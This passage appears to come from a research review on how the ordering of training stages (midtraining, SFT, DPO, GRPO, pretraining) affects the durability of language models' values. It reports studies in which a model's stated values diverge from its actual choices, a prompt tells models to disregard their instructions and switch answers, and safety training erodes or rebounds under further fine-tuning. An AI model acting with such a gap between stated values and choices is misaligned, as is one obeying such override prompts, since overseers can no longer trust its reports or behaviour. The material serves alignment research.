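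The content of post-training may matter more than its length. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping business in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trade routes. In one arm, the dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules, and in another they maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both arms on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict. For the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, with 190 million tokens of midtraining documents, the charter version chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

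Earlier material can therefore determine a model's motive when post-training does not. The result changed when the researchers replaced just 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter version endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its stated values no longer matched its choices.

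The effect of midtraining also depended on the post-training method. In a separate experiment on a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after SFT, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Some models that did reason in writing quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

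These results partly support the objection. Post-training can easily override material from midtraining, even when only a few post-training examples conflict with it. But Baines and colleagues placed all their documents in midtraining, so they did not test whether teaching values from the first token of training would make them hold up better. Minder and colleagues' early models kept their lead through extra training on chemistry, which did not contradict the constitution. It is unknown whether they would keep it through training on conflicting examples or through large-scale reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues list the reinforcement learning question as an open problem.

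## Swapping and interleaving post-training stages

Few researchers have reordered post-training stages to measure the effect on values, although doing so costs far less than repeating pretraining. The most thorough attempt found large differences between the final models, but most of the difference seems to come from which training method used the one-sided data, rather than from the order of the stages.

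### Five paths through SFT, DPO and GRPO

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and held out the other half for testing.

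For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 mixtures, in which the first group's answer was the target in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples. In SFT, the target is the text to imitate. In DPO, it is the chosen response, and the other group's answer is the rejected one. In GRPO, it earns the reward. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B along five paths: SFT alone, SFT–DPO, SFT–GRPO, SFT–DPO–GRPO and SFT–GRPO–DPO. In the main experiment, only the last stage's mixture varied, and every earlier stage used an even split.

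The agreement score measures which group a model sides with. If its answers match the first group's most common answer on n₁ test questions and the second group's on n₂, the score is

Agr = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

A model that gives the Democratic answer to 77 questions and the Republican answer to 23 has an Agr of 0.77. The amplification score compares this with p, the first group's share of the training examples. It is Agr − p when p is above 0.5 and p − Agr when p is below 0.5, so a positive score means the model is more one-sided than its data.

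One Llama model, trained in the order SFT–GRPO–DPO with 60% Democratic answers in the last stage, had an agreement score of 0.77, so its amplification score was 17 points. Another, trained in the order SFT–DPO–GRPO, needed 80% Democratic answers in the last stage to reach a similar agreement score of 0.74, so its amplification score was −6 points.

The next table averages the published amplification scores, in points, over the three models and three pairs of groups. The scores cover mixtures from 10% to 90%, leaving out the even split. A model that always sided with the majority in its data would score 25.

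| Path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT–DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT–GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT–DPO–GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT–GRPO–DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, paths ending in GRPO amplified least. SFT–DPO–GRPO scored lower than SFT–GRPO–DPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups, all but Qwen on education. On party questions, the gaps for Llama (17 points) and Qwen (12 points) are well outside the variation across three training seeds, but the gap for OLMo is 4 points, which could be chance.

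Part of the amplification comes from counting only the model's top answer. If the training data splits 60/40 between two answers, a model that matches those probabilities exactly still has the first as its top answer every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every path, most for SFT, and they warn that the ranking of the paths can change. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

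### How much of the gap is due to order

Swapping DPO and GRPO in this design also swaps their data. In SFT–DPO–GRPO, DPO trains on an even split and GRPO on the tilted mixture, and in SFT–GRPO–DPO it is the other way round. The 8.5-point gap between the two arms is therefore not due to stage order alone. The two-stage paths SFT–DPO and SFT–GRPO involve no reordering but differ by 7.7 points, and this gap suggests how much the choice of method contributes.

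The paper's appendix allows a cleaner comparison. For a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained 198 three-stage versions of Llama on the party questions, with various mixtures in every stage. In 27 pairs of these models, the order of the stages differs but SFT, DPO and GRPO each keep the same mixture. The appendix classifies every model as Republican (agreement score below 0.4), neutral (0.4 to 0.6) or Democratic (above 0.6). In 23 of the 27 pairs, both models fall in the same class.

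In some of these pairs, the researchers started from a neutral SFT model and used DPO and GRPO to train it in opposite directions, with all-Democratic answers in one stage and all-Republican answers in the other. The model ended up on the side DPO had trained it toward, whichever stage came last. DPO and GRPO used the same learning rate, so the method evidently mattered more than recency here.

Three of the four exceptions come from series of runs with erratic results. For instance, after all-Democratic SFT and all-Republican DPO, the model ended up Democratic when GRPO rewarded Democratic answers 90% of the time, but Republican when it rewarded them 100% of the time. The fourth exception looks more like a real effect of order. Starting from an all-Republican SFT model, evenly split DPO followed by all-Democratic GRPO produced a Democratic model, while the reverse order left the model Republican.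 These three classes are broad and could hide smaller differences.

Any effect of stage order shrinks on new questions, where SFT–DPO–GRPO and SFT–GRPO–DPO differ by only 1.4 points on average and the direction of the difference varies. The models also may not have learned opinions at all. When the researchers listed the options in reverse, the models usually leaned toward the opposite group, apparently because they had learned to prefer high or low option numbers, which happened to coincide with one group's answers. Studies of longer, free-form answers, such as *Value Drifts*, avoid this problem.

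### Why DPO might weaken a later GRPO stage

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how GRPO learns. For each prompt the model writes eight answers, and each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four answers earn 1 and four earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the model learns a lot from the prompt. If all eight answers are identical, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. This happens often when a model is confident. A model with a 95% chance of picking an option will pick it all eight times in 66% of cases, compared with less than 2% of cases if the chance is 60%.

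DPO appears to produce that confidence. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty), models trained on evenly split data scored below 0.25 after SFT and about 0.7 after SFT–DPO. A GRPO stage after DPO would then have little variety in its sampled responses to learn from and would leave the model close to neutral. DPO learns from fixed pairs, so it does not have this problem when it follows GRPO.

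The researchers call this "one possible explanation" and tested it only indirectly. They measured the finished models' confidence but did not report how often the responses within each GRPO group agreed during training. They also did not test whether restoring the variety, for example by sampling at a higher temperature, would close the gap.

The explanation that DPO weakens the GRPO stage that follows fits the paper's own results for only two of the three models. If it were right, adding DPO should reduce amplification, which happened for Llama and OLMo with all three pairs of groups. For Qwen, amplification rose with all three pairs, for example from 1.9 to 6.1 points on party.

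### Removing a preference the model already has

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues first gave Llama a preference and then tried to remove it with a later stage. For the most extreme starting points, where SFT had used only one party's answers, the table shows the share of opposing answers the second stage needed to bring the model back to roughly neutral.

| Second stage | Starting all-Republican | Starting all-Democratic |
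|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | Between 60% and 70% |
| GRPO | Not reached, even at 100% | 80% |

The loss functions explain much of this. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the probability it has in the data, wherever the model started, so an even split pulls it back to the middle. DPO's loss depends on how far the model has moved since the stage began. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of the Democratic answer over the Republican one, and let q be the share of pairs in which the Democratic answer is chosen. The average loss is

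−q log σ(βΔ) − (1 − q) log σ(−βΔ),

which is lowest at Δ = (1/β) ln(q/(1 − q)). With evenly split pairs, this is zero, and the model has no reason to move however lopsided it already is.

The same formula helps explain why DPO amplifies preferences. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so with 60% Democratic pairs, the Δ that minimizes the loss is about 4.05. That would move a model from an even split to a 98% probability of the Democratic answer. Real training may not reach this minimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

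GRPO can fail because, after all-Republican SFT, the model almost never samples a Democratic answer, so GRPO rarely has one to reward. This may also explain why order mattered in one pair of runs, if evenly split DPO had already made the model's Republican answers less certain.

The stages differed in learning rate as well as method, with SFT using a rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. Larger steps alone would help a second SFT stage overwrite the first, and the researchers did not rerun the comparison with equal rates.

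Preferences were generally hardest to remove on training paths that included both DPO and GRPO. On these paths, every stage before the last used the same mixture as the initial SFT. With SFT–DPO–GRPO, no final mixture restored neutrality for 4 of the 11 starting models with Llama, 5 of 11 with Qwen and 8 of 11 with OLMo. With SFT–GRPO–DPO, the counts were 3, 7 and 0, so which order preserves more of the original preference depends on the model.

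### The same final preference with different stability

Two models can give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all favoured Democratic answers after two training stages but had different preferences after the first. They then tried to change the models' answers, either with a prompt telling the model to disregard its instructions and choose the Republican answer or by undoing half of the weight change from the last stage. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that switched to the Republican one.

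| Preference after the first stage | Prompt to switch | Half of the last stage undone |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Prompts swayed the models that started neutral most easily and had little effect on those that started Republican. The same general pattern appeared in Qwen and OLMo. One possible reason is that SFT on one-sided data makes a model's answers nearly certain, while SFT on evenly split data leaves them uncertain. When the researchers weakened the last stage, many answers from the models that started Republican reverted. This result is less informative and unsurprising, since removing part of the last update moves a model back toward its earlier weights.

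Further fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples gave a similar result to undoing the last stage. On the three-stage paths, the extra fine-tuning switched 83% of answers in the models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 28% in those that had been Democratic throughout.

These groups differ in more than the order of their training. A model that was Democratic after both stages had usually trained on more Democratic answers than one that started neutral, and "Democratic" covers any agreement score above 0.6. The comparison shows that a final score can miss differences left by earlier training, but it does not show that order caused them.

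The training path also affected what a model passed on to others. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on Llama's answers to maths, knowledge and commonsense questions, with no opinion questions. The smaller models leaned slightly toward their teacher's preferred group. The effect was largest when the teacher was trained with SFT–GRPO and smallest with SFT–DPO, even though the researchers had chosen teachers with similar agreement scores.

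### Why SFT stayed in first place

Three stages can run in six orders, and Liu and colleagues tested two. They always put SFT first because it teaches the model to reply with an option number, which the later stages and the test require. Before SFT, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. A score based on those answers would not measure opinions, and GRPO would have had few varied answers to compare.

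DPO can come first when something else sets the answer format. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, using a small added output layer that can give only two answers. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, SFT alone 89.9%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%, each in a single run.

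This result shows that DPO can work without SFT, but the two methods were almost the same in this task. Feng and Yang used a version of DPO without a frozen copy of the model, with the correct and incorrect labels as the chosen and rejected responses. With only two possible answers, that loss is identical to SFT's when β is 1, and their β of 0.2 changes its scale. The result therefore doesn't show that a base model could learn to hold a conversation from preference pairs alone.

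Reinforcement learning can also come before SFT, as it does in K2-Horizon. This works only if the base model already produces some answers worth rewarding, so an experimenter who moves SFT to the end may have to change midtraining too.

A short SFT stage that teaches only the format, without opinions, would avoid much of the problem. Every arm could start with that stage, and a second SFT stage containing the opinions could then come before or after DPO and GRPO. Liu and colleagues came close to this design when they repeated their five paths on instruction-tuned models, which can already answer questions. But they kept SFT first there too, so the other four orders remain untested.

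### Swapping blocks within one stage

Experimenters can avoid the format problem by keeping the training method the same and changing only the order of the examples. In a block swap, one model trains on block A and then block B, and another trains on B and then A. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, did 99 fine-tuning runs of this kind, including some that shuffled the two blocks together. The models in each pair trained on identical examples for the same number of steps with the same seed, which makes this a much stricter test of order than swapping DPO and GRPO.

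The training examples came from neuroscience papers, and the experiment measured an ability. In the clearest case, one block of examples asked for definitions and the other for critiques of a study's methods, and the model was tested on questions that required combining two pieces of evidence. In earlier runs, training on definitions had improved performance on such questions, and training on critiques had worsened it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 9.6 points higher when definitions came last than when they came first, and 7.75 points higher than when the blocks were shuffled. The gap between the definitions-last and definitions-first orders was 8.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 9.6 in an 8-billion-parameter one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 9.6 points when the learning rate did not fall during training.

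Siboni and Rostami recorded a prediction in advance that the more helpful block should always come last. This held for only one of the five pairs of blocks they set out to test. For three pairs, the difference could have been zero. For the remaining pair, which consisted of definitions and multiple-choice questions and was tested on causal explanations, putting the more helpful block last lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

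Training order can therefore matter a great deal even when the data is identical, but putting the most important material last does not reliably work. The automated scoring compares answers with reference texts, so some of the effect may come from answer style. Nobody has yet published an equivalent experiment on values. Such an experiment could, for example, swap a block of examples that reward candour with a block that rewards deference, then test the model on dilemmas where candour and deference conflict.

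*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) appears to find that the order of training examples makes no difference to refusals. The researchers fine-tuned five models on a mixture of harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. They ordered the training files with harmless examples first, with refusals first, with the two alternating, or at random. They scored each model by the percentage of harmful requests it refused minus the percentage of harmless ones it refused. Random order did best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce with four options.

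But the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so putting refusals first in the file didn't necessarily put them first in training. All four arms may have followed much the same random order. Zbib and colleagues point this out and make no causal claim.

Some individual scores also differed between file orders. One model, ALLaM, refused 22.7% of harmless requests with the harmless-first file and 12.2% with the refusals-first file. In a later DPO stage, two runs of Llama with different file orders refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless requests. With one seed for each and no record of the actual order, neither these gaps nor the overall result can show whether order matters. An experimenter can avoid this problem by turning off shuffling between blocks and saving the sequence of examples the model actually trained on.

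### Training on both objectives at once

Developers could also train on SFT examples and preference pairs together instead of in sequence. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that this is better than the usual order because a model gradually forgets what it learned in SFT during the preference stage. They prove that training in sequence gives a suboptimal trade-off between the two objectives, and they propose a joint method that uses a similar amount of compute and did better in their experiments.

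The basic reason is that the second stage has no term in its loss for what the first stage taught. Suppose a developer wants the lowest value of

λL_SFT + (1 − λ)L_DPO,

where λ sets the importance of SFT. At the best compromise, the two gradients cancel out, so neither objective is fully satisfied. A DPO stage run to completion stops only where its own gradient is zero. If SFT's gradient isn't also zero there, the developer could give up a little on preferences and gain more on SFT.

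In the single-weight example from the start of the report, stage A pulls x toward 0 and stage B pulls it toward 1. Running A and then B for long enough leaves x near 1, where the two losses add up to about 0.5. Joint training settles at x = 0.5, where they add up to 0.25.

Interleaving small steps comes close to the joint result. If the two objectives alternate and each step covers half the distance to its target, x ends up moving between 1/3 and 2/3. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, x stays between about 0.47 and 0.53, and it hardly matters which objective comes last.

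This argument applies when the objectives conflict and the second stage runs long enough. A short DPO stage with a small learning rate may stop near a reasonable compromise by itself. The measured forgetting also seems modest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) classes the loss in Fernando and colleagues' experiments as low, at about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But a model's values could change even if it keeps its knowledge.

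Comparing joint with sequential training doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because the DPO loss may differ as well as the schedule. DPO uses a frozen copy of the finished SFT model, which doesn't exist when both objectives start together unless the developer trains one separately. The block swaps kept the loss the same. In those experiments, shuffling definitions with critiques did worse than the best order of the two, but shuffling definitions with multiple-choice questions did better than putting definitions last.

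How much a later stage erases also depends on its training method. *Retaining by Doing* compared SFT with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. In both Llama and Qwen models, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting while matching or exceeding SFT on the new task. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a second SFT stage removes an existing preference more easily than GRPO does. Later SFT may therefore erase more of the values learned in an early stage than later reinforcement learning would, provided the rewards don't favour different values.

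### Safety training before or after reasoning training

Developers of reasoning models must decide whether to put safety examples before or after the training on maths and code. The evidence is indirect. Safety training should benefit from recency if it comes last, but it may also erase some of the reasoning ability if it is done with SFT. If it comes first, all the later training could weaken it. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, mixing in safety examples preserved most of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. This supports mixing over either strict order, although chemistry fine-tuning is a much milder test than large-scale reinforcement learning.

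A direct test would need three arms trained on the same safety and reasoning examples: safety first, reasoning first, and both mixed throughout. Besides compliance with harmful requests, it would have to measure reasoning accuracy and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Otherwise, an order might look safest only because it makes the model refuse more requests of every kind or leaves it less able to carry out harmful ones.

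## Giving models with different histories the same further training

The Llama models that gave similar answers on party questions showed a latent effect, because further fine-tuning changed those answers more easily in some models than in others. To detect such effects, researchers give models with different histories the same extra training and compare the models before and after it.

A model with two weights can show how identical outputs hide such a difference. Suppose its output is the product ab. One copy has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both output 1, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose both are then trained toward an output of 0, using the loss (ab)²/2 and a single step of size 0.1, which lowers a by 0.1 × ab × b and b by 0.1 × ab × a. The copy with equal weights then outputs 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the other outputs 1.95 × 0.3 = 0.585,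 a change more than twice as large.

Further training can reveal a tendency or weaken it. Baines and colleagues used their crew-assignment examples to reveal one, because a model's motive in a task can't be observed until the model can do the task. In studies of forgetting, researchers instead teach a model one thing, train it on another, and measure how much of the first remains. In either case, a difference in how much earlier training the models received could still explain the result.

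### What more pretraining adds out of sight

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) ran an early version of this design. They took evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 1B and fine-tuned each one separately on four tasks: summarising, writing questions, spotting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 6,000 training examples.

On the last of these tasks, scores did not improve during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, until the benefit levelled off at around step 424,000. Pretraining had apparently taught the model something useful that did not show in its scores until it was fine-tuned. Other abilities improved during pretraining but did not benefit from fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint.

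Fine-tuning could also remove abilities. Models fine-tuned on classification scored 61.4% lower on writing tasks than the untuned checkpoints, while models fine-tuned on writing kept their classification scores. Part of this difference is probably a floor effect, since Sun and Dredze note that the untuned checkpoints scored near chance on classification, so those scores had little room to fall.

These results showed that a model can change between checkpoints even when the measured curve is flat. They don't measure a schedule effect, because later checkpoints have trained on more data. The experiment also used one small model and a fixed number of passes through the fine-tuning data, which may have left some checkpoints closer to convergence than others.

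### Putting fine-tuning data into pretraining

A developer with a small specialised dataset can use it only for fine-tuning or also mix it into pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, compared the two approaches on three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, using either general text alone or a mixture with 0.1% to 5% specialised text from the start. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset until its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

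| Dataset | Reduction in final loss from early mixing | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

A figure above 100% means the small model with early data beat a model three times its size that had no early data. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test, although the reductions in loss look small.

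The early arms trained on far more specialised text, with about 33 extra passes through the dataset at a 5% share. The other arm could not have made up the difference in fine-tuning. It was allowed to repeat the data for as long as that helped, but it began to overfit after about five passes. Many more repetitions were possible when the same data was a small share of a general text mix. A model that had already made 33 passes through the music data during pretraining even overfitted less in fine-tuning than one training on it for the first time. The experiment therefore shows that mixing the data in early lets a developer repeat it more, but it can't separate the effect of the extra repetition from the effect of timing.

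Baek and colleagues advise developers to add specialised data as early as possible, but their results on smaller datasets are an exception. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding it as 1% of the last 20 billion training tokens worked better than including it from the start at any share they tried. One of those shares, 0.1%, also gave the model 200 million tokens of music in total, or about seven passes through the dataset, so adding the data later worked better even when the amount was equal. With 3 million tokens, even the late start led to overfitting. Datasets about values can be small, so this exception may matter more for them than the general advice.

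Replay mixes general text back into fine-tuning. At a 10% share, it helped the models pretrained on general text alone, but they remained well behind early-mixed models fine-tuned without replay.

### Music remembered after chemistry

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, added a third training stage and matched the amount of data. In their main experiments, they pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music data, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens from another domain, such as chemistry. They varied λ, the fraction of the music dataset that also appears in pretraining, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, using music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Even the largest dataset at λ = 1 made up only about 3% of pretraining.

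The experiment had two versions. In one, every model was post-trained on the music until its loss stopped improving, regardless of its earlier training. In the other, called compute-matched, every model made exactly one pass through the music across pretraining and post-training combined. For example, with 300 million music tokens and λ = 0.25, 75 million were used in pretraining and 225 million in post-training.

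| Loss on held-out music as λ increases | Post-training until converged | One pass in total |
|---|---|---|
| Right after post-training | Almost unchanged | Rises |
| After fine-tuning on chemistry | Falls | Falls |

In the one-pass version, every arm trains on the same data, so the difference between arms comes from the schedule. Before the chemistry training, the model that received all its music data in post-training did best on music, which looks like an ordinary recency effect. After the chemistry training, it did worse on music than models that had trained on some of that data earlier. Choosing a schedule by testing right after post-training would therefore have selected the one whose music performance held up worst under further training.

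Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after further training. But they describe retention as improving steadily as λ rises, which suggests that a developer who cares only about retention would do best to put most or all of the music into pretraining.

A model can also appear to remember more because it learned less of the new subject. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with many learning rates and plotted the loss on the new data against the loss on the old. They then compared the frontiers, meaning the runs in each arm that no other run in that arm beat on both losses. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the frontier in all four combinations of datasets. At 1 billion parameters, it helped again when the post-training data was music.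 Results were mixed for instruction data, the case nearest to ordinary assistant training. Early exposure helped with Tulu 3, a newer instruction mixture that includes chat and safety data, but not noticeably with FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

The researchers also tested two changes to post-training itself: a 1% share of replayed web text, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. In the small models, both improved retention beyond what early exposure achieved alone. In the larger ones, replay helped preserve general text but added little to retention of the music. Dropout helped with the music but often made the models somewhat worse on general text. Combining the two with early exposure gave the best frontier for the music.

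Their explanation uses a network much like the two-weight model above, in which each feature's strength is a product of weights. If both weights are 0, the gradient on each is also 0, so the feature can never start to grow. In this simplified setting, a model that saw no music in pretraining has no music-specific features, so post-training on music has to change features that general text also uses. Later training on chemistry changes those shared features again, and the model loses what it learned about music. A model with early exposure to music has separate music features, which training on chemistry does not activate and therefore does not change. Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so at most this describes a tendency.

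Feng and colleagues looked for the same tendency in OLMo 2 7B, whose pretraining they could not change. They fine-tuned its SFT checkpoint on chemistry and measured the loss on 50,000 SFT examples before and after. The loss rose less on examples that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, those familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This fits their explanation, but familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as using plainer language.

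### Do models spring back toward pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a well-known theoretical argument that language models are elastic, meaning that after alignment training, a little further training sends them back toward the behaviour they learned in pretraining. This implies that pretraining is even more important.

1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With an ideal code, a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token predicted at 1/2 takes 1 bit and one predicted at 1/8 takes 3. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the code.
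2. Treat the model as one compressor of limited capacity for a pool of three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a little later fine-tuning data D₃. Each counts in proportion to its size.
3. Increase D₃ slightly and calculate how the compression of D₁ and D₂ changes. If the frequencies of different texts follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, the change for D₂ is larger by a factor proportional to k = |D₁|/|D₂|.
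4. Further training therefore disturbs alignment much more than it disturbs pretraining.

For Olmo 3 7B, k is about 130 if D₂ is the SFT data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a stiff spring less than a weak one.

The theorem treats the training data as an unordered pool, so taken literally it implies that moving a text from pretraining to post-training changes nothing. The compute-matched music experiment found that it does make a difference. The theorem accounts for how much of each kind of data the model sees, but not for the recency that makes the latest stage so influential in practice. The paper also derives an increase in its "normalized compression rate" and interprets it as damage, but that rate is a constant minus the code length, so an increase would mean shorter codes and better compression. The case for a pull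 toward pretraining therefore has to rest on the experiments.

One set of experiments tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. The researchers split a pass of SFT into thirds, saved a copy of the model after each, and had the copies answer held-out prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). Training backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Between the first two copies of Llama 2 7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss even if training backward is no easier.

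A second set of experiments tested for rebound. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, which were favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better, but declined faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The decline was steeper in larger Qwen models and in later TinyLlama pretraining checkpoints. The pattern for film reviews persisted when the researchers used DPO for the negative training, and when they trained on the negative examples first.

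Elasticity isn't needed to explain why a safe model becomes less safe when trained on unsafe replies. The more surprising result is that extra positive training left models worse off afterwards. The TinyLlama comparison is the most direct test of the effect of pretraining, since the checkpoints received the same further training. But the later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in more than the amount of pretraining data, and any change that makes a model respond more strongly to fine-tuning could produce the same curves. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity to single training examples, and argues that those furthest from what the aligned model would predict cause most of the reversion.

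### A later test and a different explanation

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found rebound again in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with three training seeds. Models trained to be safe quickly lost their safety on harmful data, and models trained to misbehave quickly recovered on harmless data. However, they explain the pull without reference to the size of the pretraining data. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model's safety is

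−P⁺C⁺ + P⁻C⁻,

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the model's probabilities of giving a safe or an unsafe answer, and C⁺ and C⁻ measure how far each kind of answer is concentrated on a few wordings. If the two are equally concentrated, with C⁺ = C⁻ = C, a model that is safe 90% of the time has a pull of −0.8C and one that is safe 10% of the time has a pull of +0.8C. Either extreme is unstable, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

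The theory predicts that a model taught to be safe with narrow, repetitive examples will lose its safety faster. To test this, the researchers prepared four sets of safe replies, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster from the same starting level, even when the further training used Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions that don't encourage harm. This result is therefore better evidence of an internal pull than a loss of safety after training on unsafe replies would be.

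In another experiment, the researchers trained models on one behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until every model was back to about its starting score, and then reintroduced the original data. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, whether the behaviour was safe replies, misaligned replies, or positive or negative film reviews. If the reversal had simply returned the models to their pretraining behaviour, they should all have relearned at the same speed. The result resembles the faster relearning of a lost language in speech recognition models.

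The longer first stage was also a higher dose of training, so this latent effect is not a schedule effect. Huang and colleagues say that they could not directly measure the forces in their theory, and that the theory covers only SFT on limited data.

### From forgotten music to forgotten values

Most of these experiments measure loss or skill at a task. Concluding from them that values taught early will last longer requires several further inferences, some better supported than others.

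The best-supported conclusion is that models with similar scores can differ in their dispositions. Besides the relearning results, Minder and colleagues found that a small gap between models on dilemmas widened after identical SFT, and Wen and colleagues' two checkpoints differed in resistance to attack after the same fine-tuning.

There is less evidence that values taught earlier survive unrelated training better than the same dose taught later. The closest test is again Minder and colleagues' further training on chemistry. The early models kept their lead afterward, but each arm had only one run. Tice and colleagues' models all held roughly steady under unrelated fine-tuning, so that test could not show which placement lasts longest.

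Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether compassion for animals lasts through further training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show it, using either report-like documents or question-and-answer pairs, then gave both versions the same ordinary instruction tuning. A model judge scored each version's answers to 26 questions.

| Unrelated instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
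|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of documents had vanished by 5,000 examples. The table doesn't show whether the compassion had vanished too, because both versions had learned it and there is no model without it for comparison. Unrelated training even raised the question-and-answer version's score, so the score seems to depend on something besides compassion, perhaps fuller answers. The documents also supplied about 27 times as many tokens to learn from. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding of persistence. They suggest that the starting point may matter, since they added documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, while Tice and colleagues began with base models. Nobody has tested this hypothesis about order with the same documents.

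It is also unclear whether teaching a value early protects it against later training that opposes it. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used opposing data, but they taught the original behaviour only in fine-tuning and did not compare this with teaching it earlier. The explanation for the music results, that early music features survive because chemistry does not use them, gives some reason to doubt that it would. Training a model to flatter users would act on many of the same features as earlier training in candour, so the candour might get little protection.

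Finally, a lower loss doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Suppose early exposure raises the probability of a candid reply after further training from 2% to 4%, while the probability of a flattering reply stays at 10%. The loss on the candid reply falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, which would be a large improvement in any of these experiments, but the model is still more likely to flatter. Feng and colleagues came closest to testing this with the Tulu 3 mixture, which includes safety examples, but they reported the average loss on it, not how often the models refused or complied.

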